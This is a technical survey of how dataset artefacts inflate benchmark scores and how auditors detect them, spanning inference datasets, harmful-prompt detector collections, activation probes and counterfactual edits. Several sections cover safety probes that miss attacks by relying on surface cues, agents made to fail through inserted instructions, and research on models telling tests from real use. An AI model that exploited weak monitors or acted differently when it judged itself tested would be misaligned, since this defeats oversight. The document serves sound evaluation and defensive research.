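In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, the goal is to choose which of two warrants, or unstated assumptions, connects a reason to a claim. If the reason is "It is raining" and the claim is "You should take an umbrella", the correct warrant is "It is bad to get wet". The alternative, "It is good to get wet", would support the opposite claim. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that the language model BERT scored 77% on this task in its best run, only three points below the average for people without training. They doubted that 1,210 training examples could have taught it so much about arguments.

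Niven and Kao defined three quantities for a cue. Its applicability is the number of examples in which one warrant contains the cue and the other does not. Its productivity is the share of those examples in which the warrant with the cue is correct, and its coverage is their share of the whole dataset:

productivity = correct choices / applicability

coverage = applicability / number of examples

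With two options, a cue helps if its productivity is above 50%. The strongest single word was "not". The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the expected accuracy of always picking the warrant that contains "not" and guessing at random when both or neither do.

| Part of the dataset | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy of the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% | 60% |
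| Validation | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| Test | 52% | 77% | 52% |
| All | 61% | 64% | 57% |

The rule helps on the training set but hardly at all on the test set, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's 77%. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is" and "do", and in pairs such as "will not". To measure the combined effect, they trained BERT on the warrants alone. Its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised that by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. These gains add up to the six points between 71% and 77%, so they concluded that cues accounted for all of BERT's performance.

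That sum is weak evidence because it uses the best of 20 runs for each score. In the median run, BERT scored 67.5% on the warrants alone. Adding the reason lowered the score to 57.4%, and adding the claim instead lowered it to 50.3%.

Niven and Kao's mirrored test set provides much better evidence. They copied each example and negated its claim, which makes the other warrant correct. If the claim becomes "You should not take an umbrella", the right warrant is "It is good to get wet". Every pair of warrants now appears twice with opposite answers, so a classifier that uses only the warrants gets exactly half right. BERT, trained on the original examples, fell to 53% in its best run and 50.5% in the median one. It had evidently not learned to use the claim to choose between the warrants.

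### Claims without evidence

Schuster and colleagues also ran a partial-input test on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset whose bigrams they had counted. They trained BERT on the claims without the Wikipedia evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always predicting the majority class. NSMN, a leading system that used the evidence, scored only about eight points higher.

Some of this could come from world knowledge, which may help a classifier identify false claims. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained a different claim-only network twice, once with pretrained word vectors, which carry some world knowledge, and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the pretrained vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of its advantage over the majority class did not depend on the pretrained vectors.

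The negation phrases from the bigram count, such as "did not" and "refused to", are a likelier source. Schuster and colleagues attribute these phrases to the way annotators altered true claims to make false ones.

Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set of 956 pairs from 239 original ones to cancel these cues. One original pair has the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that he is English. They wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence make him American. Swapping the evidence between the two gives two more pairs, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so no word or phrase in it can predict the label.

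NSMN's score fell from 81.8% on the supported and refuted pairs in FEVER's development set to 58.7% on the pairs generated for the symmetric set, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. *Learning from others' mistakes*, a 2020 paper on training methods, reports a similar drop for BERT, from 85.6% to 55.1%.

These scores should be compared with 50% only if all four pairs in each group count. Schuster and colleagues chose only original pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly. A system that got all of those right from the claim alone would get only one of the other three pairs in each group right, or about 33%. NSMN's 58.7% on the generated pairs therefore suggests that it made some use of the evidence. The drop may also have occurred partly because much of the new evidence is false, and a model that has learned that Tim Roth is English may rely on that instead of the text.

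### A low score does not clear a dataset

Feng and colleagues built two versions of SNLI to show how a partial-input test can miss an obvious artefact. For the simpler one, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A classifier that sees the premise can read the label from it, but a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, because every hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels.

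A premise-only test would catch that, so the other version splits the clue between the two sentences. The premise starts with code word A, C or E, and the hypothesis starts with B, D or F. The pairs A+B, C+D and E+F mean entailment, and the other six are divided between contradiction and neutral. The label is therefore predictable only from both code words together.

Feng and colleagues also found a natural example. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI's hypotheses alone and 74.6% when it also had the last noun of the premise. The gain equals 15% of the hypothesis-only classifier's errors. For example, the hypothesis-only classifier mislabelled "The young boy is crying", but adding the noun "camera" led to the correct label, contradiction. In similar training examples, children smile at cameras. The classifier still uses only one word of the premise, although one could call this association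 common sense instead of an artefact.

A low score can also result from how the auditor runs the test. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29% for two large language models. It concludes that the dataset is robust to simple artefacts because random guessing would give 33.3%. But the scores are F1, which combines precision and recall. With three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer gets 33% accuracy but an F1, averaged over the labels, of only 17%. The models also had no opportunity to learn SEA-NLI's cues unless they were first trained on its hypotheses.

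Large language models can sometimes predict the label without the evidence, even when a classifier trained on the remaining text cannot. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages. A classifier trained on the yes/no questions alone did no better than always predicting the majority class on the three most recent test sets. Yet large language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence, most likely because they had learned the answers in training. A dataset like this may therefore be a poor test of reading even if it has no wording cues.

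### A high score does not show that a trained model ignores the rest

A partial-input classifier has to rely on cues, but a model that gets the whole example may learn to use all of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. On SNLI, it scored 70% when trained on hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on complete pairs.

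Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI examples and another 300 from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. They selected examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, about a girl walking an ox in a green field, but follows from the new one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label.

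The full-input RoBERTa got about 73% of the edited SNLI examples right and about 75% of the others, so it often overrode the cue. A full-input bag-of-words model got only 16% of the SNLI examples right. However, the "they don't" in the paper's title is too strong. RoBERTa's accuracy was 42% when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment, and its overall score was well below its usual 91%. Some of the new examples may be harder, but Srikanth and Rudinger accept that the model sometimes relied on the artefacts.

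Two systems with equal scores can also be solving different examples. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) compared a word-based classifier with GPT-4.1 on 163 failed runs by AI agents. The task was to name the turn where each run first went wrong. The classifier received each turn separately, while GPT-4.1 received all the turns so far. Each was right on 82 runs, but both were right on only 36. This is another reason to distrust Niven and Kao's sum, which assumes that the warrant-only model and the full model succeed on the same examples.

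### Current datasets and large models

Hypothesis-only classifiers score higher when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT on hypotheses written by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and it scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on SNLI's crowd-written hypotheses. Even a classifier that used only ten words exceeded 60% on the model-written data.

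Researchers have also applied partial-input tests to logs of AI agents. In one benchmark, researchers made an agent fail by inserting an instruction at a single step, and a judge has to find that step. Xu and Gao trained a classifier to score the agent's reasoning at each step on its own. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of a text-game agent, whereas GPT-4.1, given the full run, found it in 58.8%. In this agent's logs, the reasoning also stopped after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. That rule clearly relies on an accident of how the data were made. It is less clear whether the classifier also relies on an artefact, because some faulty steps may state the mistake openly.

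*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) traces a similar problem to the labels. Replaying one benchmark's failed runs verified a decisive step in only 11.1% of them. The remaining labels follow a convention that tends to place the failure where the agent gives up, so always choosing the last step does very well.

For inference data, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide the most direct recent evidence on large models. A simple hypothesis-only classifier scored 54.3% on MultiNLI but only 42% to 43% on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool strong models. They then removed all nouns from the test examples and calculated the share of above-chance performance that each system retained:

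R = 100 × (score on reduced input − chance) / (score on full input − chance)

Systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI and only 14% to 29% on ANLI. To rule out that models remembered MultiNLI from training, the researchers built new examples from recent Wikipedia text, some in MultiNLI's style and others without its best-known cues. With nouns removed, the eight large language models kept 50% to 75% on the MultiNLI-style examples and 37% to 57% on the cue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free examples. The set is small, with 316 examples in these two styles, and most had a single volunteer annotator. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer. But with complete sentences, every model scored at least 93% on the cue-free examples, so the models could draw inferences without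 the familiar cues.

Some auditors still train a classifier on the reduced input, while others now prompt a large model with it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, flags questions that three large models can answer by majority vote from the options alone. Prompting shows what a capable model can infer from the remaining text, whereas training shows what a classifier can learn from regularities in the particular dataset. The two methods can give different results, as they did on BioASQ, so a results table should label them separately.

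Results from prompted models also need correcting when the model favours one label. With nouns removed from the input, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI examples and, by raw accuracy, kept 22% of its above-chance performance. This estimate rose to 49% after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score to remove any constant preference.

### How to report the test

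A partial-input score should appear alongside the majority-class score on the same test set and the score of any simple rule that fits the task, such as choosing the last step or the longer response, all using the same metric. On a benchmark for identifying which agents in a group made mistakes, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on one form of F1, nearly level with GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only exactly correct lists counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

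The report should also include the full-input score. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, argues that a new NLI model should have to beat the hypothesis-only score instead of the majority-class score. That is a sensible minimum, but beating it does not prove that a model reasons, and the margin does not measure how much it reasons.

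The classifier's strength affects the result, so it helps to name the classifier used. On SNLI hypotheses, Román Jaimes got 61.6% with a small ELECTRA model, while Feng and colleagues got 70.1% with BERT. It is best to use both a simple classifier, whose most predictive words are easy to inspect, and a stronger one that can pick up subtler patterns. If training involves randomness, it is better to report the median and spread of several runs than a single best score, which would hide failed runs. Five of Niven and Kao's 20 BERT runs on the full input failed to train.

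A report of this test should state how the training and test examples were split, and related examples should be on the same side. In SNLI, for example, each premise has several hypotheses, and one worker may have written many of the hypotheses. Xu and Gao kept all runs of the same task together and scored each rule only on runs they had not used to choose it.

Finally, the auditor should report a confidence interval. For independent examples, an approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test examples. For example, RoBERTa's 42% on 50 edited examples has an interval of about 28% to 56%. When examples come in groups, the auditor should randomly resample whole groups with replacement many times, recalculate the score each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

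Xu and Gao's result for another agent system shows that a small part of the input can be enough to predict the label. They trained a logistic regression on other tasks, using only the words of one step's reasoning at a time. It found the faulty step in 95.2% of 3,276 runs (95% interval 94.3% to 96.0%), while always choosing the final step would have been right in 52.1%.

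## Finding repeated templates and traces of the source

Word counts can miss an artefact that lies in the form of the texts. For example, the frame "Write a … that explains how to …" may occur only in prompts labelled harmful, but its words are common everywhere, so a count may not flag any of them. A multiple-choice layout or the house style of one source can also reveal the label.

Sources matter because many datasets combine several older ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets to train detectors of malicious prompts. One of them, Mosscap, contains attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. Its roughly 10,000 examples are all malicious and all include the same instruction to the chatbot. A detector can classify them correctly by recognising that instruction, without learning anything about attacks.

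### Sentence frames

To find templates whose words vary, an auditor can replace each word with its part of speech and count the sequences that recur. "Where is Paris located?" becomes adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) describes this procedure for sequences of four to eight tags. The procedure keeps the 100 most frequent sequences and the text they match, so that someone can read the examples.

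*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) calls a template spuriously predictive of a subject area if it is significantly more frequent there than in the whole dataset. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of those two frequencies, so an auditor can replace subject areas with labels and rank templates by PMI, just as with words.

Shaib and colleagues also describe a model that apparently relied on a frame. It answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same tags as the question about where Paris is, although "France" is an obvious response to almost anything about Paris. For a more controlled test, they trained OLMo 2 models on 21,606 statements in which each kind of fact had its own frame. The largest model completed 94% of the statements correctly in the usual frame and 40% in a frame taken from another kind of fact. It completed only 13% correctly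 when the frame was made of random words with the right tags, so the tags alone were not enough.

The fall from 94% to 40% is less worrying than it looks, because Shaib and colleagues used neutral wording, such as one thing having "a fundamental association" with another, to avoid giving away the subject. The sentence frame was therefore the main clue to which fact they wanted. The experiment shows that models can learn to use sentence frames, but not how often they do so when the words are informative.

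### Near-duplicates

A search for near-duplicates finds examples that share both a frame and much of their content:

1. Calculate a similarity score for every pair of examples.
2. Choose several thresholds, since there is no agreed point at which two texts become duplicates. At each one, count the examples that have at least one match.
3. Repeat the count on a sample of the same size from an unrelated dataset. The sizes must be equal because each example has more chances of a match in a larger set.
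4. Read the groups of matches and check their labels. A large group with a single label may be a template.

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found considerably more duplication in two widely used sets of harmful prompts than in equally large samples of school mathematics problems. The comparison used thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99.

Each group of near-duplicates should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, as should SNLI hypotheses that share a premise. Otherwise, the test score may be too high. Splitting the data this way does not remove subtler signs of a shared source, such as formatting or typical length, which can link texts that are too different to count as duplicates.

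### Recognising the source

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reports that models could do well at classifying news by memorising each website's label. The accuracy of every model tested fell by more than 10% when no website appeared in both the training and the test data.

An auditor can test how recognisable the sources are by training a classifier to name the dataset each example came from. Fomin did this with features taken from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the internal numerical states the model produces as it reads a prompt. The classifier named the right dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin compares this with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets, but because the datasets differ in size, a fairer baseline is always naming the largest, which would be right about 14% of the time.

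A high score here is harmless if every source has the same mix of labels. In Fomin's collection, the mix varies widely. After Fomin merged two sets of password attacks, six of the 17 remaining datasets were entirely malicious and five were entirely benign. The published counts imply that always choosing the most common label in a prompt's source dataset would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "benign". Any audit of a combined dataset can include this calculation, which needs no model training.

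Patterns linking keywords to labels can also reveal which data a model learned from. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a trained classifier associated each keyword with each label, then compared these associations with those of a second classifier trained only on the dataset they were testing for. A high correlation suggested that the first classifier had also trained on that dataset. For emotion datasets, the method had an AUC of 0.98, meaning that in about 98% of comparisons, a classifier trained on the dataset would score higher than one that was not. The method was slightly worse than the best rival on texts labelled by the writer's native language, where the datasets had fewer keywords in common.

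Gobeajă and colleagues caution that a closely related dataset can also produce a high score. Their method needs access to the model's internal weights. Some of the associations may be legitimate, such as "delighted" with happiness, so a match is evidence about the training data but does not show that the classifier relies on artefacts.

### Holding out a whole dataset

The usual way to test a classifier on combined data is cross-validation, which splits the shuffled examples into several parts and uses each in turn as the test set. Every source then contributes to both training and testing, so recognising the source remains useful. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this:

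1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, and compare the results with those from cross-validation.

Fomin applied this to about 105,000 prompts. The malicious ones included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email). The main classifiers were probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations. AUC here is the chance that a malicious prompt scores higher than a benign one. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the probe was trained without data from the test dataset. Three other models had similar or larger drops, the largest from 0.998 to 0.829.

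Fomin also compared accuracy with and without the same source in training for six datasets that have official test sets. The two scores for each dataset come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
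| Mosscap (password attacks) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (political bias and overridden instructions) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

A classifier can easily use the source as a shortcut when a dataset has only one label, but the largest drop in the table is for a dataset split evenly between the labels. In a separate comparison of five mixed datasets, Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 percentage points and concluded that single-label datasets do not explain the problem. The comparison only partly supports this conclusion, because Fomin does not state whether the single-label datasets were also removed from training. If they stayed in, shortcuts learned from them could still have caused errors on the mixed ones.

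Accuracy can also drop in leave-one-dataset-out testing because the held-out dataset contains a new kind of attack as well as coming from a new source. Without Mosscap, for example, the training data contain no password attacks. The test can also be too easy if a similar dataset remains in training. When Fomin held out two collections of direct harmful requests together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Duplicates have the same effect, because holding out one dataset leaves copies of its examples in the others. About 10.5% of the examples, all of them benign, had an exact duplicate in another dataset, so removing duplicates would probably make the drop larger.

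### Source and safety signals overlap

To look for particular shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt. The probe gives each feature a weight. Fomin measured how much of that weight remained when a dataset was left out, and took the worst case:

retention = minimum over datasets of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

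Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and most of these depended on single-label datasets. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 7 at 0.3 and rising to 28 at 0.7. Six of the 14 were much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones in the combined data, so simply comparing the two labels would have made them look like good evidence of an attack.

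Deleting the 14 features barely changed the AUC, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the 14 caused the gap.

A second experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points overall, although it should have risen if these directions carried only information about the source. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy on one set of email attacks rose by 21 points, while accuracy on attacks hidden in the output of software tools fell by 34. Fomin concludes that the signals for source and safety partly overlap, but that this is "not proof of causal entanglement". Deleting whatever identifies the source may therefore also delete information that the detector needs.

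### Keeping the structure and changing the content

Holding out a dataset changes both the form and the content of the test prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to change only the content. They trained each probe on activations from a Gemma, Llama or Qwen model, using one dataset of malicious prompts and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets.

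GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label was now "benign", but the probes chose it for only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts, depending on the model and datasets. That was 63 to 91 percentage points below their accuracy on the original data.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process, and to what they call instructional patterns, the phrasing and structure typical of the malicious datasets. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove those patterns, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly.

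The evidence for instructional patterns is strong, but the edited prompts may exaggerate their effect. MaliciousInstruct, one of the malicious datasets, has only 100 prompts, and Wang and colleagues reserved a fifth of the data for testing. Yet they report scores such as 11% and 37% on its edited version, which are impossible with a single test set of 20 prompts. This suggests that they edited the whole dataset, including prompts the probes were trained to classify as malicious. A probe might then give an edited prompt the old label because the prompt is a near-duplicate of a training example, rather than because of a general pattern.

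Wang and colleagues also describe superficial pattern learning as "inherent to the probing paradigm", which goes further than their results. When the training data consist of one malicious dataset and one benign one, every prompt's source matches its label, so training doesn't teach the probe to separate the two. More varied data seem to help. With Llama-3.1-8B, their probes detected 15% or 42% of the prompts in AdvBench, a malicious dataset absent from training, depending on which malicious dataset they were trained on. Fomin's probe detected 91% of AdvBench, also without training on it. The comparison favours Fomin, whose training data included a similar dataset, but it suggests that the choice of sources accounts for some of the failure.

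It is also unclear how much the probes miss. When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the models understand harmfulness. But this test used the original prompts, in which trigger words and typical phrasing could still give away the answer, so the edited prompts would have been a better test.

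### Separating format from context

The same problem affects research on evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. Benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, so the probe may learn to recognise the layout instead of whether the model is being tested.

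Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context by collecting prompts for all four combinations. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable user messages as benchmark questions. The casual evaluation prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing how well models follow dialogue. Devbunova trained the standard probe on only the first and third groups in the table, after matching them for length, and the paired probe on all four groups. Both probes used activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

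| Prompts | Context | Format | Called "evaluation" by the standard probe | Called "evaluation" by the paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Real use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

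The standard probe evidently followed format rather than style, since rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. The rewriting also introduced a new artefact, because DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in the answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Anyone who uses a language model to build a control set should check it for new cues.

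The paired probe's 7.2% is harder to interpret. Devbunova takes it as a sign that the probe learned the context once the format no longer predicted the label. But the paired probe had trained on other prompts from all four groups, whereas the standard one had never seen a rewritten message. It is also unclear what in the first line of an everyday dialogue would show that it belongs to a test, so a probe that labels all such lines as evaluation may just be recognising MuTual. Testing the paired probe on casual evaluation prompts from a dataset it had not trained on would help settle this.

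Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same four groups to test the models' own judgements instead of a probe's. Across 32 runs with open models, the best AUC was 0.622, where 0.5 is chance, and several models that had done well on ordinary transcripts were mostly responding to format. On another set of questions, about whether a model was under its developers' oversight, probes kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions, even though the rewrites cut one Gemma model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. This makes it less likely that probes detect only surface wording. It is compatible with Devbunova's result, since only the four-group data pair each format with each context.

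Another approach is to match the training prompts from the start. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, in which one prompt suggests a test and the other real use. None of the pairs come from the four datasets used to evaluate the probe. Matching the prompts removes layout as a cue, but some of the prompts that suggest a test explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the probe could still learn to detect those words.

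## Testing whether a trained model uses a cue

A cue can predict the label in a dataset without affecting a trained model's decisions. The cue may be too rare to have affected training, or the model may predict the label well enough from the rest of the text that the cue adds nothing. Word counts and partial-input tests describe the data, so they cannot show whether a particular model uses a cue. To find that out, an auditor has to change the cue and see whether the prediction changes.

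Ravuru and Srivastava do this in four steps, which suit any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Take examples that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it predicts, such as negated hypotheses that are neutral. Check whether the model gives them the predicted label more often than it does examples without the cue.
2. Make counterfactual edits, which remove the cue with as little rewriting as possible and leave the correct label unchanged.
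3. Check each edit. Code can confirm that the cue is gone, and a second reader who doesn't know the intended label can judge whether it still holds.
4. Compare the model's probability for the associated label before and after each edit, and average the differences.

The quantity in the last step is

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A negative average means that the model became less confident in the associated label once the cue was gone.

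The first step takes little work, but it can only flag a possible shortcut. BERT correctly classified 62.1% of the 87 neutral pairs with a negated hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set, compared with 84.6% of all pairs. This gap is consistent with BERT treating negation as a cue for contradiction, but those 87 pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

### From 625 patterns to nine and six

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the procedure to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI, using the ten patterns that remained of GPT-4o's original 625.

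All ten patterns passed the first step for both models. GPT-4o then wrote the edits, and Qwen3-32B judged the labels. The researchers counted a pattern as confirmed if the average probability fell by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. They confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same across three training runs of each model. The runs used the same edits, so repeating them checks for random variation in training but not for flaws in the edits.

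The table shows six of the ten patterns. The study gives one average change per pattern without naming the model, but the figures must be BERT's, because they include drops of 7 to 10 points on patterns where RoBERTa dropped by less than 3.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by premise and hypothesis | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
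| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolute words in premise and hypothesis | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| Always/never pattern | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

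The odds ratio was a poor guide to how much the model used a pattern, since the largest drop came from a pattern with a fairly low odds ratio. But the drops are hard to compare because the edits differ in size. Removing a "not" may mean changing only a few words, whereas cutting the overlap to two words means rewriting most of the sentence, and some of the 15-point drop may come from the rewriting.

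### How far to trust the negation result

Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 7.9 points on average. Across 421 pairs, a drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the published t-value implies that the individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 28 points, so some predictions must have changed a lot and many hardly at all. An auditor should also report how many predicted labels changed.

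The result depends on the edits not changing the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 left it unchanged. Half of the 100 came from a separate experiment on toxic comments, and of the 50 edits to inference pairs, 45 left the label unchanged. The other five were borderline edits, such as softening "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reading would accept them all.

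Even a few such failures matter, because even a perfect model should become less sure of contradiction when an edit makes the pair neutral. If 10% of the edits did that, and the model's probability of contradiction fell from 1 to 0 on each, the average would drop by 10 points even if the model used no shortcut. Borderline edits would probably have much less effect, but this worst case is larger than the 7.9 points measured, so it would be worth recalculating the effect using only edits that a person has approved.

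Removing the cue can also fail. One original hypothesis about temples in Nepal contained "neither", "nor" and "no one". In the edited version, the temples "cannot" take the pagoda form because the style is "unknown". The study's code checks for "can't" but not "cannot", so it classified the edited version as free of negation. If BERT treats "cannot" like "can't", such edits make the measured effect too small.

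Another difficulty is that GPT-4o removed all the patterns it could from an example at once, including four from the Nepal pair. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is therefore an upper bound on what each pattern contributes. This holds only if all the patterns shift the prediction in the same direction. For toxic comments, they also removed patterns one at a time, and one of the ten then failed the test for BERT.

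A control edit, which changes a similar amount of text but leaves the cue in place, would show how much of the effect comes from rewriting. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a simple version with a BERT classifier of offensive tweets. Replacing "white" with a blank symbol changed 33.3% of predictions and replacing "!" changed 7.6%, while replacing a random word changed 1.8%.

### A strong cue and a weak test

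A high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses a cue, but the always/never pattern, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite as evidence, is a poor example. BERT's average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation. The pattern failed the test mainly because there were only 27 pairs, which left a 95% confidence interval running from a drop of about 17 points to a rise of about 2.

They put the test's power at 0.34, so it would detect an effect of the observed size about one time in three. At their own threshold of 0.01, the power would be only about 0.15, and raising it to 0.8 would take about 120 pairs. They still consider the result consistent with the model not using the pattern, but it is equally consistent with a substantial effect, so the pattern should count as untested.

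More pairs would not be enough, however, because every hypothesis that matches this pattern contains "never", "none" or "no", which are all on the negation list. Removing the pattern usually removes a negation too, so negation alone could account for the 7.4 points. To test whether "always" in the premise has any additional effect, an auditor would have to edit only the premise.

The description of RoBERTa as "immune" to three patterns needs similar caution. In the published run, the p-value for the pattern with "no" or "none" was 0.91, which suggests little or no average effect. For the other two patterns, the p-values were 0.10 and 0.17, with at most 75 pairs, so a modest effect is still possible.

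### The control on sentiment data

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried their test where they expected it to find nothing. They trained BERT on two sets of film reviews, the short sentences of SST-2 and the much longer texts of IMDB, and tested patterns made of words such as "superb" and "awful". Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples. The test confirmed none of them, and the average drop was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB.

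The study explains this partly by arguing that the task measures sentiment words. That argument doesn't fit the appendix's claim that models "have learned to ignore" the correlations, since a good model should use such words.

The design of the edits offers a simpler explanation. An edit that removes "superb" but keeps the review positive must leave or add other praise, and an IMDB review has 231 tokens on average. A model could therefore use "superb" as one piece of evidence among many and hardly change its prediction without it. Erasing the directions in BERT's internal representation that were linked to the eight IMDB patterns cut accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the erasure removes more than the words themselves.

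Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a similar difference with the numerical ratings in IMDB reviews. Deleting the rating changed 9% of their model's predictions, but reversing it, so that 9 became 1, changed 34%. Deletion can therefore understate how much a model uses a cue when the rest of the text supports the same label.

The sentiment control shows, at least for one model and one training run, that the test does not flag every strong correlation, but not that it would catch a real shortcut. To check that, an auditor needs a model that is known to use a cue. Singh (2026) created one in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* by putting negative SST-2 sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training sentences followed this rule, a small Llama model's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from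 93.2% to 49.0%. A counterfactual test that missed this cue could not be relied on to find subtler ones.

### Contrast sets and HANS

Counterfactual edits remove the cue and keep the label. To build a contrast set, people usually make small changes to test examples that keep the cue but change the correct label. They then check whether the model's prediction changes to match. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises are an example. Hand-written examples tend to have more reliable labels than automatic edits, but they take more work, so contrast sets are usually small.

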